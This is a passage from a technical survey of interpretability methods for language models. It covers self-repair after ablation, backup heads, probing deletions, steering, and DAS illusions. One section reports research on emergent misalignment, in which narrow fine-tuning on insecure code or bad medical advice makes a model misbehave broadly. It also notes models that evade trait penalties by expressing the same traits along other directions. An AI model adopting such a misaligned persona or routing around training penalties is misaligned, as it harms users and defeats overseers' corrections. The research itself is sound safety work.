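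Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, deleting a helpful head even raised the correct token's score. Rescaling by the final normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as approximate because the ratio is unstable on individual tokens.

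They also traced part of the effect to *erasure neurons*, which partly cancel what an earlier component writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Deleting the head together with the same set of neurons on every prompt would therefore leave much of the compensation in place.

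### Backups or counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* applied joint deletion and freezing to the heads in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads help the model supply the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Deleting all three lowered the score difference between the right and wrong names by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as deleting each group separately and adding the results.

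Freezing the eight backups after deleting the name movers lowered the score by a further 0.57, so their response helped preserve the behaviour. This evidence is not decisive, because freezing eight random heads lowered the score by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread (±0.37). Freezing the eight heads that the study's own method selected lowered it by 0.90, which is much clearer evidence.

The backups might have responded to any deletion of similar severity. To check this, the study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effect of deleting them. It then ranked the other heads by how much more important they became after each deletion. The ranking identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94 when the name movers were deleted, compared with 0.40 for the matched sets. The response therefore depended on which heads were missing.

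*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes such backups as dormant until the deletion activates them. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this, pointing out that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. As the signal weakened, the response of a component that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, while a proportional response would follow a straight line.

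Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its original level to its level for a statement with the opposite truth value and then well past that, and measured how 81 later components responded. Between those two levels, the contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

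Of those 68 components, 52 were *counterweights*, whose support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. Support from the other 16 fell as the signal weakened. These proportions may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

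The GPT-2 results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* fit this account fairly well. The backup group was already contributing 0.57 before the deletion, and its response grew with the number of name movers deleted. But Ahmad and colleagues tested the four newer models on only one task, at one token position. The responses were also linear only within the signal's normal range and levelled off beyond it, so a component could behave like a counterweight within that range and more like a switch outside it.

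A model may also compensate for a removal in more than one way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) deleted ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were deleted, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so. The study then kept the retrieval heads but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, but the backup heads hardly did. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to other changes that follow a full deletion, while the suppressing heads seem to respond directly to the missing signal.

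### Layers that undo a deletion

In some models, layers routinely cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, which could also undo a deletion. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

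The study scaled one layer's update up or down and recorded how the next layer responded. Doubling the update made the next layer oppose it more, and shrinking it had the reverse effect. Removing the update completely made the next layer's update point partly in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in early layers. The study cautions that such an extreme edit puts the model in an unnatural state, and that a separate self-repair mechanism may explain this result.

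For small changes, we can estimate how much of an edit survives the next layer. Suppose an edit changes the amount along a direction by Δ, and the next layer responds by adding λΔ along the same direction. The remaining change is

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\Delta$$

If λ = −1, the next layer cancels the whole change. For example, if a researcher reduces the amount along a direction from 3 to zero, Δ is −3 and the next layer adds the 3 back. In layer pairs with strong correction, λ was close to −1 for many of the main directions in the earlier layer's update. For others it was around 0.5, so the next layer would increase the effect of a deletion by about half. These predictions use an approximation that may not hold for a change as large as deleting a whole direction.

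Researchers can check whether later layers restore the deleted component by measuring the amount along the deleted directions at each of those layers, in both the intact and the edited run. If the two amounts soon match, an unchanged score shows only that the model can do without the component for a few layers.

### A persona subspace, during and after training

Training can also change which routes are available. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment requires a particular subspace of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's internal state.

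Nadaf found the subspace before any such fine-tuning. The model read identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious, so the differences between the model's states reflected who was supposedly speaking. The main directions of these differences were similar across four unrelated subject areas, with an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

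Nadaf then deleted the subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30 throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn without it. A second model graded the answers for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Two further experiments applied the projection to the weight updates instead of the states, or to the states of a model that had already finished fine-tuning:

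| What the projection changed | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| States throughout fine-tuning | 0.0%, down from 27.7% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the projection |
| States of the fine-tuned model while it answered | 36.0% fewer | 1.6% more with a random subspace |

The random subspace held much less of the state's energy. Because the learned subspace might overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant persona, Nadaf removed any overlap as a further control and repeated the deletion during fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers was again 0.0%.

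The weight gradient determines how training changes the weights. Projecting the gradient stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the subspace. But those matrices could already write there, so training could still increase the amount along the subspace by changing their inputs. This makes the result for the weight gradient less surprising. The comparison with the experiment on states is also inexact, because that experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and this one trained only two.

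Removing the subspace from the finished model had a much smaller effect than removing it during fine-tuning. Nadaf concludes that the misalignment needs the subspace in order to form, but that the subspace accounts for only about a third of its expression afterwards. The rest might use other directions, or the deletion might be weaker at that stage. The model might also write the deleted information back at other layers, since the deletion covered only three of the 48. Deleting the subspace at every layer would test this last possibility.

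Nadaf also tried to remove the subspace permanently by editing the weights that write to the residual stream, but injection triggered the behaviour as easily as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. The model was therefore still producing these directions through other weights or inputs. This resembles rewriting, but the edit may simply have targeted the wrong weights. In a related experiment, Nadaf could attribute only 0.3% of the fine-tuning update to the subspace. Unchanged behaviour after such an edit is weak evidence about whether the model needs the subspace, because the subspace is still there.

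The successful deletion also stopped the model from giving the one kind of bad advice it had been trained to give. Nadaf had required adherence to this narrow behaviour to change by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The deletion might therefore have prevented the model from learning to play any bad character, rather than specifically from generalising to unrelated questions. Nadaf warns against treating the collapse as independent evidence, because the adherence measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so a model whose answers all become well aligned automatically scores zero.

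Other training methods have left models able to find a new route. Nadaf cites one study in which a penalty on undesirable trait directions failed because the model learned to express the same traits along other directions. In another, misalignment returned during the second pass through the training data despite a penalty on the features associated with it. Nadaf reports no such return with the complete projection.

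### Does a backup make a component unnecessary?

Mueller relates these cases to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw *preempts* Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet in the second it seems clear that Suzy broke it.

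A parallel copy is a case of overdetermination, and a backup is a case of preemption. Mueller classifies the GPT-2 backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often contribute to the same answer, but each usually has a measurable effect of its own.

Mueller also argues that deleting one component at a time would reveal the primary component but miss its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, as in GPT-2 small, where deleting the name movers lowered the score difference by 11%, which is enough to notice. If the backup were perfect, deleting either component alone would have no effect, and the test would miss both.

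McGrath and colleagues suggest using the theory of *actual causality* to decide which component is responsible. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's version lets us hold some facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw caused the breaking. Freezing a backup component is the same kind of test. This test doesn't work for overdetermination, where both rocks hit the bottle, because Billy's rock still breaks it when we remove Suzy's throw. We then have to remove both throws, as in a joint deletion.

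By this standard, a component with a backup can cause the model's answer even if the model could produce that answer without it. Researchers should freeze the backup when they want to explain how the intact model reached an answer. They should let the backup respond when they want to predict whether deleting the component will stop a dangerous behaviour, because the backup will also respond when the model is in use.

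Counterweights need a different interpretation because they oppose the answer. In the erasure neuron example, the head adds 1 to the score, but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.3 because the neuron then has less to cancel. No other component replaces the head's contribution, so 0.3 accurately measures how much the answer depended on the head. Freezing the neuron would preserve its subtraction of 0.7 and raise the measured drop to 1, which would overstate that dependence. Before interpreting a result obtained with a frozen component, researchers should check whether that component supported or opposed the answer in the intact model.

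One objection to Mueller's concern is that effects in networks vary by degree, so partial causes still have measurable effects. Mueller replies that researchers usually set a threshold for which effects count, which makes the effects yes-or-no again and brings back the problem. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits, because a few components tend to matter far more than the rest and would usually still be noticeable even if self-repair hid much of their effect. But they add that self-repair may be complete on narrow sets of prompts, which most subspace studies use.

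Mueller also argues against accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a simpler search, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others. If so, single deletions would miss the same kinds of mechanism every time, and studying more models with the same method would not correct the error.

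## When only one of the two tests shows an effect

Often only one of the two tests suggests that a subspace matters. Keeping only the subspace may preserve the behaviour even though removing it does no damage, or removing it may damage the behaviour even though keeping only the subspace is not enough to preserve it. Either result may reflect the model itself, but it may also come from how the researchers deleted part of the state or what they deleted it from.

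### A task with two known features

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova and colleagues compared the two tests on a task where they knew in advance what the answer depends on. The task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, restricted to pairs of sentences that differ in a single noun phrase. For example, "Ann bought a rose" implies "Ann bought a flower". Negation reverses the direction of the inference, so "Ann did not buy a flower" implies "Ann did not buy a rose", but not vice versa.

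The correct answer depends on two features. The *lexical relation* is whether the new noun phrase is more general than the old one, more specific, or unrelated. *Monotonicity* is whether the rest of the sentence lets us validly substitute a more general term, as "Ann bought" does, or a more specific one, as "Ann did not buy" does.

The study tested five classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models. All had learned inference from a general dataset (MNLI or SNLI), and some had extra training on HELP, a set of harder examples. The classification head turns the last layer's state at a special token, [CLS], into an answer, and the researchers edited that state. They ran INLP separately for the relation, for monotonicity, for the six combinations of the two, and for the correct answer. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent before each deletion and the change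 in percentage points after it.

| Model | Before | Relation deleted | Monotonicity deleted | Combination deleted | Answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 79.8 | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
| RoBERTa, double fine-tuning | 80.0–80.2 | +0.11 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI only | 57.2–57.4 | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 45.5–46.0 | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0 |
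| BERT, SNLI only | 49.0–50.7 | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0 |

In the first model, deleting the combinations lowered the probe's accuracy on them from 64.5% to 20.5%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six equally common classes. Yet the model answered slightly more questions correctly after the deletion. By the usual reasoning of amnesic probing, this would imply that the model uses neither the two features nor the answer, even though those features alone determine the answer.

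The zeros for the BERT models are uninformative. Probes for the correct answer scored only 47% and 42% before the deletion and hardly changed after it, so INLP had found almost nothing to delete. The large gains all come from models that had been answering only about half the questions correctly. Such a model may have been using a feature in a way that led it to wrong answers, or the deletion may have pushed it towards the more common answer.

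### Why deleting the answer did so little

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the deletions were too small. Their labels have few classes, so INLP deletes few directions in each round, and a high-dimensional state may store the same information redundantly. They add that deleting a few random directions never had an effect, so the random baseline can't reveal the problem.

Rank alone is a weak explanation. The last layer of an MNLI classifier computes three scores, for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and only the differences between them affect the choice. If that layer read the state directly, deleting two suitable directions would make those differences the same for every input, even in RoBERTa-large's 1,024-dimensional state. Kean and Boix-Adsera reduced logical inference to chance by deleting one or two directions from much larger states. In the table, one RoBERTa model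 also lost 16.5 points when the answer was deleted while another lost only 1.6, although their states are the same size and the answer has the same number of classes.

The results for single features are not very surprising, because the researchers edited the last state, and by then the model may already have combined the features into a verdict. Suppose monotonicity is m and the relation is r, each equal to 1 or −1, and the verdict is m × r. If all four pairs are equally common, the average verdict is zero for each value of m and each value of r. INLP can then delete m and r completely without changing the verdict. In that case the head no longer needs the two features, though the earlier layers may have needed both.

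This explanation doesn't work for the combinations. Each of the six combinations has only one correct answer, so if no linear probe can distinguish the combinations, none should be able to predict the answer either. A linear head would then do little better than a constant guess, unless the states had a very lopsided distribution. Since accuracy stayed at 80%, either the deletion was incomplete or the head was not linear.

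The model with double fine-tuning provides the best evidence of incomplete deletion. Completely deleting the combinations would also have deleted the answer, so it should have done at least as much damage as deleting the answer alone. But deleting the combinations lowered performance by only 1.7 points, compared with 16.5 for deleting the answer. The deletion of the combinations probably left part of the answer behind, although some of the larger loss could be general damage if INLP ran for more rounds on the answer.

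A probe could fail to detect what was left because the study used linear support vector machines, which normally penalise large weights and so can miss a difference between classes that has become very small. The head's weights, however, are fixed, and it still gives the same answer if its readout only shrinks.

**A nonlinear head.** Rozanova and colleagues set aside nonlinear copies of the features on the grounds that the final classification layer is linear. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard software for these models, that layer is linear, but the [CLS] state passes through a nonlinear step first. RoBERTa's head multiplies the state by a matrix and applies tanh to each resulting number before the linear layer computes the scores. BERT has a similar tanh layer before its final classifier. If the study edited the state before this step, as its description suggests, the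 tanh could expose information that no linear probe would find, as the final normalisation might have done in Jiang's parity-tracking Mamba.

However, it would be odd for a head to keep the same accuracy after losing every linear trace of the answer. Before the deletion, a linear probe read the answer from the first model's state with 78% accuracy, close to the model's own 80%, so the head had an easy linear signal to use. Incomplete deletion more likely explains most of the null result. Researchers could settle this by deleting the answer after the tanh, where only a linear layer remains. If accuracy still didn't fall, the deletion must have been incomplete.

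### What keep-only added

In the keep-only test (mnestic probing), the researchers added the INLP directions back round by round and passed each reduced state to the head. Accuracy rose sharply with the first few directions for the correct answer and the combinations, and nearly as sharply for the lexical relation. For monotonicity, it did not rise much faster than with random directions. The sharp rises show that a small subspace contains enough of the answer for the head to use, while the remove-only result suggests that the complement does too.

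The weak result for monotonicity is not good evidence that the model doesn't use it. Only two of the six combinations make the inference valid, one for each kind of monotonicity. If all six were equally common, someone who knew only the monotonicity would do best to answer "no" every time, just like someone who knew nothing. A subspace that held only monotonicity would therefore fail the keep-only test even if the model needed that information.

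The same argument applies to the relation, for which keep-only succeeded. Its directions probably also carry part of the verdict. Rozanova and colleagues warn that a subspace found with a probe may always include correlated features.

### Why random keep-only runs vary so much

The random controls for keep-only behaved very differently from those for remove-only. Keeping only three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes did far worse. Accuracy fluctuated as the researchers added random directions, but rose faster and more steadily with the probes' directions. They conclude that a single random baseline can mislead, because one lucky draw can make a relevant feature look irrelevant.

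It seems strange that three directions out of 1,024 could be enough, since on average they hold only 0.3% of a state's squared length. The reason may be that accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary the readout falls. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the first coordinate is positive. States for "yes" begin (2, 1), states for "no" begin (−2, 1), and all other coordinates are zero. If we keep a single random direction r with a zero reference, the first coordinate becomes

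$$r_1(\pm 2r_1 + r_2)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the first two entries of r. Both answers stay correct whenever 2|r₁| is larger than |r₂|. This holds for a share (2/π) arctan 2 of random directions, or about 70%, however many dimensions the state has. With the other 30%, the model gives both inputs the same answer and accuracy falls to 50%. A random direction therefore either works perfectly or leaves the model at chance.

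In this example, with a 1,024-dimensional state, the gap between the "yes" and "no" readouts shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size, even when accuracy is 100%. Measuring the logit difference would reveal the shrinkage. A real head adds constants to its calculations, which can outweigh such a small readout, so they may also affect whether a given draw succeeds.

The reference point also matters. If we use the average state, (0, 1), the second coordinate no longer interferes, and every random direction with a nonzero first entry gives perfect accuracy. We would then learn almost nothing from keep-only about which subspace matters.

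Rozanova and colleagues propose checking whether the successful random directions align with those the probes selected. The example suggests that they needn't align closely. A direction succeeds in the example if the answer affects it more than the state's constant part does, and a small overlap with the answer's direction can be enough.

### When removal does harm but keep-only fails

If both interventions destroy a behaviour, it may need information from both parts of the state, as with the readout a × b. Or keep-only may have created a state that the later layers can't process.

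One way to tell these explanations apart is to fill the complement with the complement of a real state from another input:

$$h \;\to\; UU^\top h + (I-UU^\top)h_{\text{other}}$$

This is an interchange intervention on the complement. It gives the model realistic values there while still removing the information about the current input. Suppose the subspace contains a, which is 1 or −1, and the sign of the readout is the model's answer. The complement contains b, which could play one of three roles:

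| Role of b | Zero reference | Average reference | Complement from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| b is 1 on every input, readout a × b | Fails | Works | Works |
| b is 1 or −1 equally often, readout a × \|b\| | Fails | Fails | Works |
| b is 1 or −1 equally often, readout a × b | Fails | Fails | Right half the time |

In the first two cases, the model doesn't need any information about the particular input from b, but the size of b has to be normal. The average state doesn't guarantee this. In the second case, the average of b is 0, a value that b never takes. The answer depends on information in the complement only in the third case.

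In this test, the other input's complement may contain that input's own answer, and the model may output it. Experimenters should therefore take complements from inputs with different answers and record whether the output changes with them. For PrOntoQA, the deduction task on which both of Kean and Boix-Adsera's interventions reduced performance, the test could show whether the model needs problem-specific information outside the logic subspace, such as an intermediate conclusion.

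Experimenters can also restore the complement in pieces. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *ScopeSAE* with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a state as a sum of a few learned features and discards the rest. Like a keep-only projection, it keeps only part of the state, but it chooses different features for each state instead of using a fixed subspace. They edited one layer per token in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing the layer whose state most influenced the prediction.

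Their 64-feature approximation of the state predicted the next token better than the original state did, lowering the loss by 0.20 nats. They then split the discarded part into a piece along the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the state most affects the prediction, and a piece orthogonal to it. Restoring the piece along the gradient lowered the loss by a further 0.11 nats, while restoring the orthogonal piece raised it by 0.33. So the discarded part contained some useful information, but most of it interfered with the prediction.

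Zeng and colleagues chose the layer using the actual next token, which could have given the method an unfair advantage. But when they used the model's top prediction instead, the loss still fell by 0.21. Discarding part of a state evidently doesn't always damage a model, so we can't assume that a keep-only test failed just because it created an unusual state.

An edited model can also score well while behaving differently from the original. The edited model's predictions differed from the original's about 4.5 times as much as they did with a standard sparse autoencoder. When the researchers trained the approximation to match the original predictions, that difference fell by 80%, and the improvement in the loss disappeared. Keep-only studies should therefore measure both task performance and how closely the edited model's outputs match the original's.

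### Deleting from the injected vector or from the state

One-sided results also appear when researchers use removal to study steering. They can remove the component inside a subspace from the steering vector before injecting it, or from the model's states as it runs. Both methods use the same formula, but they test different things.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used both operations in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open-weight models towards or away from risk and measured the effect on two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. In the tasks, a model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and the possible gain and loss both grow as it continues. One questionnaire measures personality and the other asks directly about risky activities.

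The researchers obtained steering directions from instructions about the tasks, the model's own choices in them, descriptions of risk-takers, and broad personality profiles. Directions from the model's own choices strongly affected its gambling but barely changed its questionnaire answers, while directions from the descriptions and profiles did the reverse.

They then deleted the directions that came from other sources but affected the same kind of measure. The table gives the share of the steering effect that remained, averaged over deletions of one source at a time:

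| Source of the injected direction | Measured on | Deleted from the vector | Deleted from the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Gambling tasks | 92% | 61% |
| Model's own choices | Gambling tasks | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | Questionnaires | 72% | 38% |
| Personality profiles | Questionnaires | 76% | 32% |

Deleting from the vector tests whether the effect depends on something the two directions share at the point of injection. Deleting from the states tests whether the computation between the injection and the answer depends on the subspace. This second deletion is also a much larger edit, because the researchers applied it at every layer and every token position.

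At least two mechanisms could make the second deletion have an effect when the first has none. A later layer may act as a *relay*, reading the injected signal and writing it into the subspace, which then carries it to the output. Alternatively, the model may combine the signal with a value that is already in the subspace and acts as a *gate*. Suppose the output is a × b, where b is 1 and lies in the subspace, and the injected vector has no component along b and never changes b. Without steering, a is 0 and so is the output. Steering changes a to 1 or −1, and the output takes the same value. If we delete b, the output stays at 0 whatever the steering does.

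The results suggest that the task-instruction subspace acts as a gate for steering. Deleting its directions from the states removed 58–77% of the effect that steering with descriptions and profiles had on questionnaire answers. Kocielnik and colleagues also measured how this steering changed the states at each layer. The share of the change inside the deleted subspace was only 0.6 to 2.2 times the share expected for a random subspace. They conclude that the effect "needs the subspace without pointing into it". On the personality questionnaire, the deletion also disturbed unsteered answers less than the other four deletions they tried, as expected if the subspace is a gate for steering and not part of ordinary answering.

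Another result from the same study makes this conclusion less certain. For one set of directions, a deletion that shortened the vector by only 5% removed 59% of its effect. Small overlaps can therefore matter, and one of twice the random level might be enough for a relay. The dependence also varies with the measure. On the questionnaire about risky activities, deleting learned directions typically reduced the effect no more than deleting random ones.

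Researchers could distinguish a gate from a relay by holding the amounts in the subspace at their values from an unsteered run instead of deleting them. Steering would still work with a gate, which would stay at 1, but would fail with a relay, which would be stuck at its unsteered value.

The study also deleted twelve directions for superficial features, such as large quantities, numerals and the format of a rating scale. Deleting them from the vectors left 64–66% of the questionnaire effect. Deleting them from the states left none of it (the median was −11%), whereas deleting twelve random directions left 99%, so these particular directions matter. But deleting them also changed the models' answers when there was no steering, so it may have disrupted how the models choose a number on a scale. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't treat the result as evidence that the directions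 represent risk.

### Weak components and short ones

When researchers split a vector into two parts, one part may have little effect simply because it is short. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) checks for this by lengthening the weaker part. The study steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding vectors to its attention heads' *queries*, which determine how much attention a head pays to each token. Strong steering tends to draw attention away from the few tokens that matter most, which harms the model's reasoning. The proposed method removes the component of the vector most responsible for this.

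Luo and colleagues tested the retained and removed components separately on the 20% of heads most prone to the problem. They measured truthfulness, which the steering targeted, and average accuracy on commonsense and arithmetic questions.

| Vector added to the selected heads | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Retained component | 53.5 | 66.9 |
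| Removed component | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Removed component, lengthened to match the retained one | 52.3 | 28.2 |

The retained component gave 7.4 of the whole vector's 8.4 points of improvement, or 88%, while the removed component gave only 1.7. When the researchers made the removed component as long as the retained one, it gave 6.2 points, so most of the difference had come from length. The original low score is therefore not good evidence that the removed directions have little to do with truthfulness.

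Both comparisons are valid. Comparing the components at natural length shows how much each contributes to this particular vector, while comparing them at equal length shows how effective each direction is. At equal length, the two directions steer almost equally well and differ mainly in how much they harm accuracy on other tasks. The removed component lowered it by 44.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the retained one. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control, since any large disturbance to these heads might change the truthfulness score.

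The researchers also checked whether the method preserves reasoning only because it shortens the vectors. They steered all heads and shortened the vectors on the selected ones by as much as removing the harmful component would, without changing their direction. Truthfulness was 64.5 and accuracy on other tasks was 36.4. When they removed the harmful component instead, truthfulness was 64.1 and accuracy on other tasks was 62.6. Since the vectors were equally long, the higher accuracy must come from their direction.

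The part deleted from a vector can be much longer than the resulting drop in the vector's length. In the risk-taking study, the deletion that shortened a vector by 5% removed a part that was, by Pythagoras, √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 times as long as the original vector. That makes the 59% loss of effect much less surprising. Researchers should report the length of the deleted part as well as the change in total length.

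Restoring a vector to its full length after a deletion also has a drawback, because it enlarges everything that remains. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered the emotion expressed by Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The directions for angry, happy and surprised speech were similar, and steering towards anger mostly produced speech that sounded happy. Kuli deleted some or all of the component that the emotion directions share, restored each vector's length, and used a classifier to score the speech.

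Deleting half of the shared component raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 (real angry recordings scored 0.717), but deleting all of it lowered the score to 0.016. The half deletion alone would suggest that the shared component was getting in the way, and the full deletion alone would suggest that anger required it. Steering towards surprise got worse in both cases. The full deletion also changed the vectors' directions drastically, taking the cosine similarity between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56. Testing several intermediate amounts, with and without restoring the vectors' length, would separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of enlarging what remains.

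### Finding the cause of a one-sided result

The table lists the main explanations for each pattern, an experiment to test each explanation, and the result to expect if the explanation is correct. Several explanations may be true at once.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Experiment and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-only works, removal does no harm | The deletion left copies of the variable | Refit linear and nonlinear probes on the edited states: they beat chance |
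| | A nonlinear step recovers the variable | Delete the variable after that step: the behaviour fails |
| | Another component can do the same job | Delete both: the damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects |
| | Accuracy hides a weaker preference for the right answer | Measure the logit difference: it falls after removal |
| | Many subspaces can pass this keep-only test | Keep many random subspaces of the same rank: a substantial share do as well |
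| Removal does harm, keep-only fails | The behaviour needs other information about the input | Fill the complement from other inputs: the behaviour still fails |
| | Keep-only creates an unnatural state | Fill the complement from other inputs: the behaviour returns |
| | Removal does general damage | Test unrelated tasks and energy-matched directions: performance falls there too |
| Deleting directions from the states stops steering, deleting them from the vector does not | Later layers write the signal into the subspace | Hold the subspace at its unsteered values: steering fails |
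| | Steering depends on a value already in the subspace | Hold the subspace at its unsteered values: steering works |
| | The deletion disrupts answering in general | Delete the directions without steering: the answers change |
| One component of a vector steers the model, the other hardly does | The weaker component is only shorter | Make the lengths equal: the effects become similar |
| | The weaker component has a less effective direction | Make the lengths equal: the difference remains |

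## When training the subspace produces the effect

Researchers often train a subspace until an intervention on it has the desired effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this for interchange interventions, and Kean and Boix-Adsera did it for keep-only interventions with their logic subspace. This training rewards any subspace that produces the effect, even by a route the model doesn't normally use. A random baseline can't rule this out, because random directions aren't trained to produce the effect. If a trained direction flips 80% of a model's answers and random ones flip none, the difference may come from how the model normally works, from the training, or from both.

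### A direction the model never uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

$$0\times h_1 + 2\times h_2 + 1\times h_3 = x$$

The first unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

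Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and swap in values from a run on the input 5. The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction swapped | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first two, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping either of the first two units alone does nothing, but swapping their mixture works as well as swapping the third unit. The two states have components of 0.71 and 3.54 along the mixed direction, so the swap adds 2.83 times that direction, or (2, 2, 0). Changing the first unit has no effect, but raising the second from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the output.

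Swapping the activation along a direction from one input to another changes the output only if that activation differs between the two inputs and the output depends on it. The mixed direction meets both conditions because the disconnected unit differs between the inputs and the dormant unit can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the output changes as if the experimenter had edited the variable the network uses.

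### The same pattern in GPT-2

They found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model must name Mary rather than John. The task requires information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream and that later heads read it. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between them but contributes almost nothing to the task.

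Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another among the 3,072 hidden numbers of that layer's feed-forward part. A matrix turns these hidden numbers into the 768 that the layer adds to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state can't affect the matrix's output. They could therefore split the hidden-state direction into a part that affects that output and a part that doesn't, and swap each separately. If the direction works by activating a dormant pathway, swapping only the part that affects the output should have little effect.

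Every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component. In this experiment, a direction counted as read if the three main name mover heads use it to decide where to attend. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with the share of answers that changed to the wrong name in brackets. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

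| What they swapped | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

In the feed-forward part, the trained direction had a substantial effect, although swapping the whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the component that the model ignores was removed from the direction. In the residual stream, the component that the model reads kept most of the effect. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction computed separately from what moves the name mover heads' attention between the two names, which is independent evidence that the model uses it.

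The test sentences used new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, so overfitting doesn't explain the feed-forward result. Increasing the rank didn't remove the problem. A trained 100-dimensional subspace reduced the preference by 62%, and the same split pointed to a dormant pathway.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a feed-forward part with random weights, then added the change that swapping it caused to the output of the real layer 8. This reduced the preference for the right name even more than the direction from the real weights did. The effect therefore requires only that the name information reaches the layer's hidden numbers and that the layer can write to the stream, not that the layer has learned anything. The researchers expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between two communicating components.

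### The dispute over "illusion"

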